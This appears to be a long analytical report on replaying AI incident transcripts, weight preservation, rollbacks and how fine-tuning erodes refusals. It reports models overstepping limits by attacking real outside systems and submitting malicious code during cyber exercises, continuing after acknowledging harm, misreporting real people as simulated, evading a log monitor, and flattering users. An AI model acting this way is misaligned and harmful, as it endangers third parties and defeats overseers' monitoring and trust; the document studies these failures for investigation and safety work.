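Different evidence mattered for another model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company whose name closely resembled that of its fictional target. In replays of the unedited transcript, it took some action against the company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed the company had existed for years left this almost unchanged, at about 67%. Adding a banner that forbade access cut it to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading pages and data. A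 note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, but it was wrong about whether it had permission.

### A recorded stop that seldom recurred

In one of the incidents, an internal research model at Anthropic lost contact with its assigned target when the exercise shut the machine down on schedule. While looking for the target, the model broke into an unrelated organisation's system. Near the end it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. From the transcript alone, an investigator might have reported that the model stopped behaving badly once it understood the situation.

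Anthropic replayed the run repeatedly from the moment of recognition, for up to ten actions each time. The model stopped in 5.5% of these replays. It never stopped when the researchers made the company's name fictitious, and it always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. So evidence that the company was real mattered, but it was seldom enough by itself to make the model stop, and it was lucky that the model stopped in the original run.

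How lucky this was depends on what would have happened next. If each further stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of continuing through n stretches would be 0.945ⁿ, and about half the runs would have stopped within 120 actions. But the decisions may not be independent, because a model that has explained away the evidence once may keep doing so indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

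The replays also suggested a simple precaution, which is to tell the model that it can end the task without penalty if a fault has made the task impossible. When the researchers added this instruction and replayed the incident from the point where the model found its target gone, the model gave up within four turns every time. In the fourth incident, which fits this result, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its broken exercise, failed because of an error in the testing software, and only then attacked outside systems.

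### AISI's edited summaries

AISI had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with several models, ten of which involved unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and a human reviewer rejected it.

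Järviniemi and colleagues cut this transcript just before the model submitted the code. They used the standard compaction process to condense everything before the cut into a summary, then edited the summary instead of a single tool output. They wrote up to 16 changes, such as stating that the project's maintainer was outside the scope of the exercise or that the servers it had contacted were on the public internet. A replay from an edited summary imitates a run in which the model had learned these things earlier and kept them in its summary. The model then worked for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, so nothing it did reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

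The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16 in steps of two, for a total of 225 per model. After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it continued in every replay, even with all 16 edits. Its continuing in all 25 replays at that level is compatible with a true stopping rate of up to about 11%. When the researchers added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, the model still continued in three of 25 replays (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%.

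Other models shared Mythos 5's fault. In the main comparison, six of the seven models often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The exception, Opus 5.5, never attacked. Across ten models, 42% of replays continued in some form, including preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

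These results exclude GPT-6 Astra because it so often detected that its surroundings were simulated. In 89% of runs in a separate set of simulated exercises, Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. If Astra attacks in a replay because it has correctly inferred that nobody can be hurt, the result is little evidence of what it would do to a real person. Excluding Astra was sensible, but the need to do so means the method already fails on one of the most capable models, and future models will probably be better at detecting simulations.

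AISI also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn of its attack. The further the attack went, the more often the model answered that the maintainer was simulated. To check whether the evidence justified this shift, the researchers had another model, Opus 5, assess what the tools had returned in each of 25 replays. It judged that the new evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, and in favour in only one. Anthropic found much the same drift in the model's answers when it investigated a different incident.

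### How a replay differs from the incident

Even with the right weights, a replay is a simulation of the incident. The original tools communicated with live servers, and once a replayed model does something new, there is no record of how those servers would have responded. Both groups used an AI model to generate the missing responses. An investigator can avoid this by stopping the replay after one turn, but then learns only what the model would try next.

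AISI's replays also differed from the incident even before any of the 16 edits. The original summary described real people as "personas" and one email service as a "sim", and AISI replaced these words with neutral ones in every replay. Mythos 5 kept attacking, so it didn't need the misleading words to continue, but they may have helped it to start.

Earlier misconduct stays in the context as well. In both investigations, the replayed model started partway through an attack, and a model tends to continue what it appears to have begun. This is a bigger problem when investigators give one model's history to another. In AISI's replays, GPT-5.5 often continued an attack that Mythos 5 had started. AISI also ran 100 separate scenarios in which each model got a summary of earlier failed attempts and had to choose what to do next. In these, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider,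 while Opus 5 tried in 1% of runs and Mythos 5 in 60%. The two tests count slightly different things, but the contrast suggests that much of the other models' misconduct in the replays came from the history they inherited from Mythos 5. This explanation is weaker for Mythos 5's own misconduct, because it also tried to deliver malicious code in most runs of the separate scenarios.

Grading adds further error because both groups used AI models to classify thousands of responses. AISI used Opus 5 to classify every response, including Opus 5's own, and to run the simulated world. Anthropic reasonably trusts comparisons more than single rates. Suppose the true rates before and after an edit are 50% and 25%, and the grader catches only 80% of the harmful actions. The measured rates will be 40% and 20%, both too low, but the second is still half the first. The comparison becomes unreliable if the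 edit changes how the model writes, and so how easily the grader detects harm.

As in tests before release, a model that suspects it is being tested can behave better or worse. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement in Anthropic's newer models is real, because these models also recognise alignment tests more often. In replays of its incident, however, Mythos 5 rarely (9% of the time) considered whether its tool results were simulated, so suspicion is unlikely to explain its behaviour there.

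Discarding a result whenever a model mentions a simulation would be a mistake, because models can also treat real situations as simulated. In both incidents, Mythos 5 called real people simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation during real internal work. They recommend counting misconduct in a test as evidence of a fault even if the model said that nothing around it was real.

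### What a replay can explain

Replay can show which parts of a model's context its actions depended on. It can also show that a plausible cause wasn't needed, as with the misleading words in AISI's summary, or that a recorded action was a fluke. It can't establish what the model believed. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read. At least some of those answers can't have been accurate reports of a settled belief.

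With the weights, investigators can also measure the activity inside the network while it processes the old transcript. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into sentences. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, the tool produced a description of them as real. Such tools sometimes produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express.

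Nor can replaying a finished model show why training gave it a particular tendency. To investigate that, Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and trained it again with a wider range of exercises that reward staying within limits. It then scored each version for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best:

| Version | Average score for biased reasoning |
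|---|---|
| Checkpoint from midway through training | 5.2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |
| The same checkpoint, trained with more of these exercises | 2.8 |

This shows that different training would have reduced the fault, but it doesn't show where the fault came from. Anthropic looked for a single root cause and did not find one. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but they had no access to the training data and could not test the idea.

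Investigators can also use an old transcript to test safeguards that were not running at the time. A monitor that Anthropic uses to review logs would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning described a simulation and the monitor also treated the actions as simulated. The monitor flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. This test needs only the transcript, but investigators need the model itself to find out what it would have done after an action was blocked. In a few replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a blocked action by trying a similar one.

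### Who keeps the weights and who can run them

Replaying an incident is impossible if the developer has deleted the model's weights. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all the models it has released, and of later models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. This commitment doesn't entitle outsiders to run the old models. No such commitment is necessary for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloaded it can keep a copy.

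The commitment may also not cover some of the versions investigators want most. The incident with the early Opus 4.6 checkpoint happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but not the set containing this incident. A later search started from 481 million. The checkpoint was not released and, as far as outsiders can tell, was not in significant internal use. Anthropic evidently still had it, because researchers asked it new questions after finding the incident. A safer rule would be to keep every checkpoint that has used tools for as long as its transcripts might still contain an undiscovered incident, which on this evidence means longer than seven months.

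Outsiders have more trouble getting access to an archived model than developers have storing it. AISI could replay its incident because the developers let it run their models with the cybersecurity filters off and the full reasoning visible. AISI and Anthropic also agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted ones. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is reviewing Anthropic's four incidents under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says METR gets transcripts and interviews with staff, among other things, but does not specify whether METR can rerun the models. If it can't, METR could check how Anthropic interpreted its replays but could not repeat them.

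The public can do even less. Anthropic published the main Mythos 5 transcript for others to study, but anyone who tried to replay it on one of the company's generally available models would probably not get far, because the filters on Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 all react within the first 7,000 tokens.

### Replaying a model that has since learned

Suppose Mythos 5 had gone on learning after its incident and Anthropic had kept only the latest version. Investigators could still have cut the transcript and compared one edit with another, but the results would have described the model as it was in September. Anthropic's replays on other models give an idea of how misleading that could be. The researchers took the decision point from each of three incidents and counted how often a model did not proceed with the harmful step on its next turn:

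| Incident | Model involved in the incident | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 23% | 100% | About 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | About 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 17% | Just under 50% | About 82% |

Anyone who had only Opus 5 would have concluded from the first row that the harmful step was rare, when the model responsible took it about three times in four. These are separate releases, and a few weeks of in-service learning would presumably change a model much less, but without the old weights nobody could measure how much it had changed. The developer would also have a good reason to train the fault away as soon as it was discovered, which would protect users but destroy the evidence unless someone had first saved a copy of the old weights.

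If the weights changed every hour, a 34-hour run would use more than 30 versions of the model, and the log would have to record which version chose each action. To continue the replay past the next update, investigators would also have to simulate the learning.

For one central model, the developer could save a copy every hour and keep them all. A model with 500 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up a terabyte, so a year of hourly copies (24 × 365, or 8,760) would take up about 8.8 petabytes. Deleting copies after 90 days would cap storage at about 2.2 petabytes, but the copy needed to replay an incident like January's would be deleted months before the incident came to light.

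Personal models would need far more storage. A developer would probably give each user an adapter, a small set of additional weights that modifies a shared frozen model, rather than a full copy of the weights. If each adapter is 50 megabytes, saving the adapters of 10 million users would take up 500 terabytes each time. Daily saves would reach about 183 petabytes a year, and hourly saves would exceed the central model's yearly total in less than a day. Saving only the adapters that had changed would help, though the most active users' adapters would change the most.

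### Rebuilding old weights from an update log

Instead of saving every version, a developer could save one full copy and a log of the changes after it. Take a single weight that stands at 0.500 on Monday morning, and suppose the next three updates change it by +0.020, −0.005 and +0.010. To recover its value after the second update, an investigator adds the first two changes and gets 0.515. For the whole model, with w₀ as the saved copy and Δᵢ as the change made by update i,

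wₜ = w₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ

The investigator has to add the changes in the original order and number format, since rounding could otherwise alter the result slightly.

This saves space only if the changes are compact. An unrestricted update can alter every weight, so each Δ may be as large as the model. But if the developer limited each hourly update to the size of a 50-megabyte adapter, a year of changes would take up about 440 gigabytes. Adding a weekly full copy, so that one damaged entry could not make the whole year's record unusable, would bring the total to about 52 terabytes instead of 8,760.

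The log could instead record what is needed to repeat each update: the conversations the model learned from, their order, the training settings, the random seeds, and the running averages that many training algorithms keep for each weight. An investigator would then repeat the training from the last full copy. This log might be even smaller, but it is a less reliable way to recover the model. Each update starts from the result of the one before, so a rounding difference in one update affects every later one, and the rebuilt model could drift away from the one that caused the incident. If the developer also logged a hash of the weights after each update, the investigator could check whether the reconstruction was exact. If it wasn't, they would have to show that the rebuilt model behaved closely enough to the original without having the original for comparison.

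Privacy is the other difficulty with logging ingredients. If a user asks the company to delete a conversation that went into Tuesday's update, nobody can exactly repeat that update or any later one made before the next full copy. A log of weight changes would still be usable after the deletion, but the changes might contain traces of what the user wrote.

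## Pinning a version and reversing a bad release

Saved weights are useful to customers and developers as well as investigators. Pinning a version and rolling back a release both require the old version to be running, or at least ready to run.

### Snapshots, aliases and retirement dates

OpenAI's API, like Anthropic's, has accepted both fixed names and aliases. The name "gpt-5-2025-08-07" refers to the version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025, whereas an alias can later point to a different model. Google's *Model versions* explains that Google's auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable version, so customers get each new model without changing their code.

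In OpenAI's API, the alias "chat-latest" points to a model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to the alias on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. In June it pointed to ChatGPT's Instant model, but by August it pointed to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI recommends other models for products in regular use.

A model name that includes a version number can also come to refer to a different model. On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. It also deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was only eight weeks old, and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Unlike the undisclosed substitution discussed earlier, Google announced both changes, but a customer who missed the announcement would have had no reason to think that "gemini-3.7-flash" meant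 a new model.

Companies eventually retire every snapshot. The table compares OpenAI's current policy with Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and with Google's recent practice.

| Company | Minimum notice | Recent example | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for most models, three for specialised versions; previews may get two weeks | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December | The API rejects them |
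| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Haiku 3: notice on 19 February 2026, retirement on 20 April | They fail |
| Google | None stated in its changelog | Gemini 3.5 Flash: the changelog announced the deprecation and the rerouting together | They go to Gemini 3.6 Flash |

A failed request breaks the customer's product, but at least the customer notices. Rerouting keeps the product running on a model the customer may never have tested. Rerouting is probably better for a holiday planner, but an error message is safer for software that reads medical letters.

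OpenAI doesn't always give the notice it promises. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027, three months later. Its policy allows a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in the announcement. Customers' fine-tuned versions disappear along with their base model. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service to new jobs on 6 January, and after that a customer with a fine-tuned GPT-4o can't simply repeat the training on a newer model.

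### What a customer gains by pinning

Suppose an insurer uses a model to find the accident date in claim letters and has checked its answers on 2,000 letters. If the insurer pins a snapshot, those results continue to apply to the weights it is using, whereas an alias may later point to a different model. When a new version comes out, the insurer can run it on the same letters, look at every answer that changed, and switch when it is ready.

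Pinning also narrows the search for a cause when something goes wrong. If the insurer's error rate jumps while the snapshot stays the same, new weights aren't the cause. Anthropic tells customers that if a previously stable model ID starts behaving unexpectedly, the most likely explanation is an update to Anthropic's infrastructure.

These updates can matter a good deal. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how its software encoded images for them. The names stayed the same, but the models became better at visual tasks, and the company advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If the insurer's letters were scans, its evaluation results from the first three days would have been out of date. Even an improvement can break a product, for instance if the insurer had added a rule to correct an error that no longer occurred.

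Customers also control less of the configuration than they used to. GPT-6 Astra does not accept custom temperatures, and Google deprecated temperature and two other sampling settings in July 2026. A customer can pin the weights of such a model, but the provider decides how to sample from it. Anthropic also warns that deprecated models are likely to be less reliable than active ones, so an old snapshot may become harder to reach before its retirement date.

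The main drawback of pinning is that the customer keeps the old version's faults and puts off the work of switching. OpenAI suggests replacing the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna. A customer who pinned that snapshot and ignored later releases will have to adapt to more than two years of changes in the three months before the shutdown.

People who use a chat app have much less choice. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that when the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models. Anyone in the middle of a long project with GPT-5.1 therefore had to continue it in ChatGPT with a different model.

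### A careful release

Developers can't avoid changing models, but they can find out whether a change is bad before it reaches everyone. A careful release has six parts:

1. **Regression tests.** The developer runs the old and new versions on the same saved prompts, including ones that exposed past failures. It looks at individual answers as well as the average, because a new version could fix 30 old failures, introduce 30 new ones and get exactly the same score.
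2. **Shadow traffic.** The system sends copies of real requests to the new version, but users see only the old version's replies. This tests the new version on current requests without exposing anyone to its mistakes.
3. **Canary release.** A small share of users, perhaps 1%, get the new version's replies.
4. **Staged expansion.** The share rises in steps, for instance to 5%, 25% and then 100%, with a pause at each step to collect evidence.
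5. **Stopping rule.** The developer decides in advance which results will halt the release, and who can halt it on other grounds.
6. **Rollback.** The old version stays loaded on enough servers to take all the traffic back.

Shadow traffic, much like the simulated deployments that Williams and colleagues ran, can't show how users would respond to the new version, because they never see its answers. The developer also has to block or simulate the new version's tools, or a shadow copy of an agent could send a second email or place a second order.

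A canary does show how users respond, and it limits the damage if the new version is bad. If a service handles 10 million requests a day and a new version raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, a full release causes 10,000 extra failures a day, while a 1% canary causes 100. It is best to assign users, not individual requests, to the canary so that nobody switches versions during a conversation.

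Most of this practice comes from ordinary software engineering. Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google adapted it for machine learning in *The ML Test Score* (2017), a checklist of 28 tests for systems about to go into service. Two of the tests check whether the team tries a new model on a small share of traffic first, known as a canary release, and whether it can roll the model back. A team got half a point for doing a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for automating it. Its overall score was the lowest of its scores in four areas, so a team could not make up for careless releases with good monitoring.

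The checklist dates from when most models ranked adverts or filtered spam, and wrong answers were fairly easy to count. With a chatbot, someone has to define a failure before a canary release can detect an increase in failures.

### How large a canary has to be

Suppose the old version fails on 0.1% of requests and the developer wants to know if the new one fails twice as often. The standard formula for the number of requests needed on each version, known as an arm of the test, is

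n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.002. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real doubling four times in five. The required sample is 7.84 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 requests for each version. If the failure rate had doubled, the developer would expect about 24 failures from the old version and 47 from the new one.

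A 1% canary on a service with 10 million requests a day collects the roughly 23,500 requests needed in under six hours, though it would be wise to wait at least a full day because people ask different things at night. A small company with 1,000 requests a day and a 10% canary would need 235 days, which is longer than the notice OpenAI gives before retiring most models.

Detecting rarer problems or smaller increases takes many more requests. Detecting a rise from 0.001% to 0.002% takes about 2.4 million requests per arm, or more than three weeks of the large service's 1% canary. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.11% takes about 1.6 million. The developer can use a somewhat smaller canary if the other 99% of the traffic already provides a precise estimate of the old version's rate.

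The formula also assumes that requests are independent, but one user's bad conversation can produce ten failures. If each user makes ten requests, and outcomes for the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the developer needs 1.9 times as many requests, or about 45,000 per arm.

Another problem is that repeated checks produce more false alarms. If a team applies the 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stops the release at the first failure, it will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time when nothing is wrong. A simple correction is to require a result at the 0.5% level at each check, but the team will then miss more real problems or need more requests. For a safety problem, I expect many developers would prefer the extra false alarms, since an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than a bad release.

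Overlapping releases are hard to judge separately. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. Their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first found hard to distinguish from normal variation in users' feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had most of these safeguards in place when it released an update that became one of its best-known failures. It had already given GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, five major updates in under a year, all under the same name. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the next update went wrong.

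The update combined several changes to training, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has 30% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.68 to 0.62. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. Two changes that each shift the balance slightly could therefore pass their own tests but together produce a model that flatters users.

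The updated model generally did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI relied on the favourable evaluation and A/B results despite the testers' doubts.

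A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The test relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings, and the company had just trained the model partly on such ratings. Testing more users would have strengthened the evidence that people liked being agreed with.

The release and its reversal took less than a week:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began the rollout |
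| Friday 25 April | It completed the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | It concluded that the model was not behaving as expected, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | It began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Sam Altman announced that free users had the old version back and paying users would follow |

The last entry comes from MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025), which also reports widespread mockery of the model on social media. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

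The prompt change was a stopgap that OpenAI could make within hours. The rollback took longer because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The rollback was possible because OpenAI still had the earlier weights and knew how they behaved. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

### Whether the new rules worked

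OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for some releases, and committed to announcing even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

About five weeks later, the company rolled back another model, a new snapshot of o4-mini meant to improve the length of replies. It withdrew the snapshot less than a week after releasing it because automated monitoring detected more content flags. The release notes describe this in one sentence and give no figures. The monitoring worked, but the case provides little evidence about the promise to block releases, since the snapshot had already reached users.

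GPT-6.1 Astra provides better evidence. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but cancelled the release in September, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, the model was less lazy than its predecessor but worse at being honest about what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. In early 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress rather than to block releases, so its practice seems to have changed. Outsiders can't tell how often the company has released models despite similar doubts.

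Smaller mistakes can last longer than larger ones. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time in the Extended setting, and it did not restore the old level until 4 February. The fix did not require reversing any weights, but it did depend on someone noticing the mistake.

### What a rollback leaves undone

A rollback changes the answers people get from then on. It doesn't help someone who has already quit a job on a flattering chatbot's advice. Some of the bad version's output, including its flattery, may also remain in conversations and saved memories that the restored model can still read. To remove that influence, the developer also has to find and delete the text.

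Developers can't recall weights they have published. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. If it found a serious fault in one, it could publish a corrected version and warn people, but anyone who had downloaded the original could keep using it.

A rollback also needs an old version that is ready to serve, which takes compatible software and enough chips as well as the archived weights. Anthropic retires models to make room for new ones and hopes to make past models available again at some point. An archive of retired models may be enough for a few investigators, but a developer could not move millions of users to one of them within a few hours.

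Reversing a bad release may mean rolling back something other than the weights. When Claude Opus 4.1 got worse in late August 2025, Anthropic rolled back its serving software, according to a notice quoted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025). Returning to older weights would not have helped if the faulty software was still running them, which is one reason to keep the full release record described earlier.

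Rolling back a model also brings back the old version's faults. According to the release notes, the April update to GPT-4o had also improved how the model solved science and maths problems and when it saved memories. Users lost both improvements in the rollback. Reversing an update that fixed a security hole reopens the hole. Anthropic could reverse its changes to Claude Code one at a time because they were separate pieces of software. OpenAI had combined all its changes in one set of weights, so it could not remove the flattery and keep the better maths without retraining the model.

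### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Users sometimes want a rollback that the developer did not plan. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it made older models almost impossible to select in ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *It Took Just 24 Hours of Complaints* reports that people complained the change had broken their workflows, and that within about a day Altman said the company would bring the old model back. Information Age's *OpenAI changing ChatGPT 5 after user backlash* describes how members of an online group for people in relationships with AI models were distressed after losing access to GPT-4o overnight.

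OpenAI (2026) says it restored GPT-4o because some subscribers preferred GPT-4o and needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT permanently, and it did so 15 days later, on 13 February. In May 2026, it gave users more notice for GPT-4.5 (30 days) and o3 (90 days).

GPT-4o remained available through the API, but the snapshots now due to be shut down are from August and November 2024. They predate the updates ChatGPT users received in 2025, so they are not the exact model those users missed.

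These objections complicate any attempt to judge a model by its popularity. Some people valued GPT-4o for the same agreeableness that, in a stronger form, had led OpenAI to reverse the April update. Their attachment doesn't show that the model was good for them. But withdrawing a model people rely on can also do harm, and a longer notice period would have required little from OpenAI except computing capacity.

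### Reversing a model that learns in service

If a new version of a frozen model behaves badly, the developer can return to the last version that behaved well. If a model keeps learning in service, there may be no obvious version to return to. Suppose it updates every hour, and after 30 days someone discovers that it fails twice as often as it did at the start. The developer has 720 saved checkpoints and needs to find the latest one without the fault.

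If the fault appeared once and stayed, the developer can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. Ten tests are enough to search 720 checkpoints. But if the failure rate rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, each test needs about 23,500 graded answers and still misses the fault one time in five. If five of the ten tests fall on bad checkpoints, the chance of catching the fault in all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. To be safe, the developer would need to run much larger tests or go back further than necessary. If the fault grew gradually, someone must also decide how much of it is acceptable.

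A checkpoint that passes its tests may still be compromised. An attacker could teach the model to misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase, which ordinary tests are unlikely to include. In that case, the developer should look for the attacker's first conversation in the update log and choose a checkpoint saved before it.

Returning to day 12 of 30 discards 18 days of learning, including corrections that had nothing to do with the fault. It is tempting to keep the current weights and subtract only the bad update, but later updates depend on it. Take a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards a target with each update:

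| Update | Target | With the bad data | Retrained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 (bad) | 3 | 1.75 | Skipped |
| 3 | 1 | 1.375 | 0.75 |

The bad update added 1.25. Subtracting it from the final 1.375 leaves 0.125, but the weight would have reached 0.75 without the bad data. The third update had already reversed part of the increase, so subtracting the full 1.25 overcorrects.

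The safer method is to start from the clean checkpoint and repeat the later training without the bad data. This works best when the developer can identify that data, such as the conversations of one attacker. It would not have worked for a fault like GPT-4o's, which came from how training weighed the feedback. Repeating the training with the same rewards would produce another sycophantic model, so the developer would have to change the rewards too.

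Conversations from after the fault are also suspect, even if nobody meant any harm, because people were replying to a model that was already misbehaving. Someone who was used to flattery might have given a thumbs-down to the first honest answer, and the repaired model would learn from that rating. Whatever the developer keeps, the retrained model is one nobody has used. It needs regression tests and its own canary release, with learning either switched off or equally limited in both arms so that the versions don't change during the comparison.

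Separate copies for each user would make reversal harder still. Testing 10 million copies with 3,000 prompts each would take 30 billion requests. The developer could reset every copy to the shared starting model, but users whose copies were fine would lose everything those copies had learned. Repairing the shared model and keeping each user's adapter might preserve more, but the adapters were trained with the old weights and could behave differently with the new ones.

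A more practical arrangement would give each copy regular restore points and use monitoring to decide which copies to test first. A rollback could then erase a week of the copy's learning instead of a year. Users might still object, perhaps more strongly than GPT-4o's users did, since no other copy would have learned the same things. The developer would also need authority to roll back a dangerous copy against its owner's wishes, which is possible only if the copy runs on the developer's servers.

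## How much does a weight update disturb tested behaviour?

Small weight updates don't always have small, predictable effects, so a developer who lets a model learn in service can't keep relying on old test results, even with a little allowance for drift. Experiments since 2023 show that training on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals, and that training on one narrow task can change its answers to unrelated questions. Researchers have found ways to keep behaviour steadier, but none is precise enough yet to replace a new test.

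### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little more for a particular job. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that this could make a model comply with more harmful requests even when the new training data contained nothing harmful. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises some of the explanations, including that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and that it depends on a small fraction of the weights. In either case, later training could disturb the effects of safety training by accident.

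A model that learned during deployment would go through many updates, so their combined effect matters more than the effect of one. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two small open models on three harmless tasks in a row (writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions). They tried all six orders and tested the models on 240 harmful requests. On average, the share of these requests that the models answered rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral 7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama 3 8B.

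The order of the tasks made a large difference. Llama answered 10.4% of the harmful requests after learning the science questions as its first task, but 47.7% on average after learning them as its last. In one order, the final update to Mistral lowered its rate from 72.9% to 57.9%. So a developer couldn't measure each update's effect separately and add up the results.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried to prevent the damage by adding 500 saved examples to each task's 5,000. In one method, replay, the model learned to refuse the harmful requests among them and answer the harmless ones. In another, distillation, training penalised the model if its token scores on these examples moved away from the original model's. The table shows the results for Mistral, averaged over three orders. The last column covers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

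| Mistral 7B | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| After ordinary updates | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| With replay | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% |

Distillation is the most useful of these methods for someone who wants old test results to stay valid, because it changed both rates by only about five percentage points. It also preserved the original model's faults, including answering about half the harmful requests. Five points is still a hundred times the 0.05% drift limit in the earlier example, although these prompts are far harder than ordinary traffic. Scores on the three tasks were similar under every method, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the changes in refusals.

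In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) estimated which directions of weight change mattered most for safe behaviour in Llama 2 7B and largely removed those directions from each update. They then gave the updated model 200 harmful prompts and, if its refusal rate had dropped by more than 5%, a short course of safety training. Three ordinary updates, on medicine, law and code, cut the model's safety score from 91.4 to 43.6. When the updates were made with the new method, the score fell only to 85.2. Only three of 15 updates required the extra safety training. However, 200 prompts can reveal only large changes. Even if the model refused all of them, its true failure rate could be as high as 1.5%.

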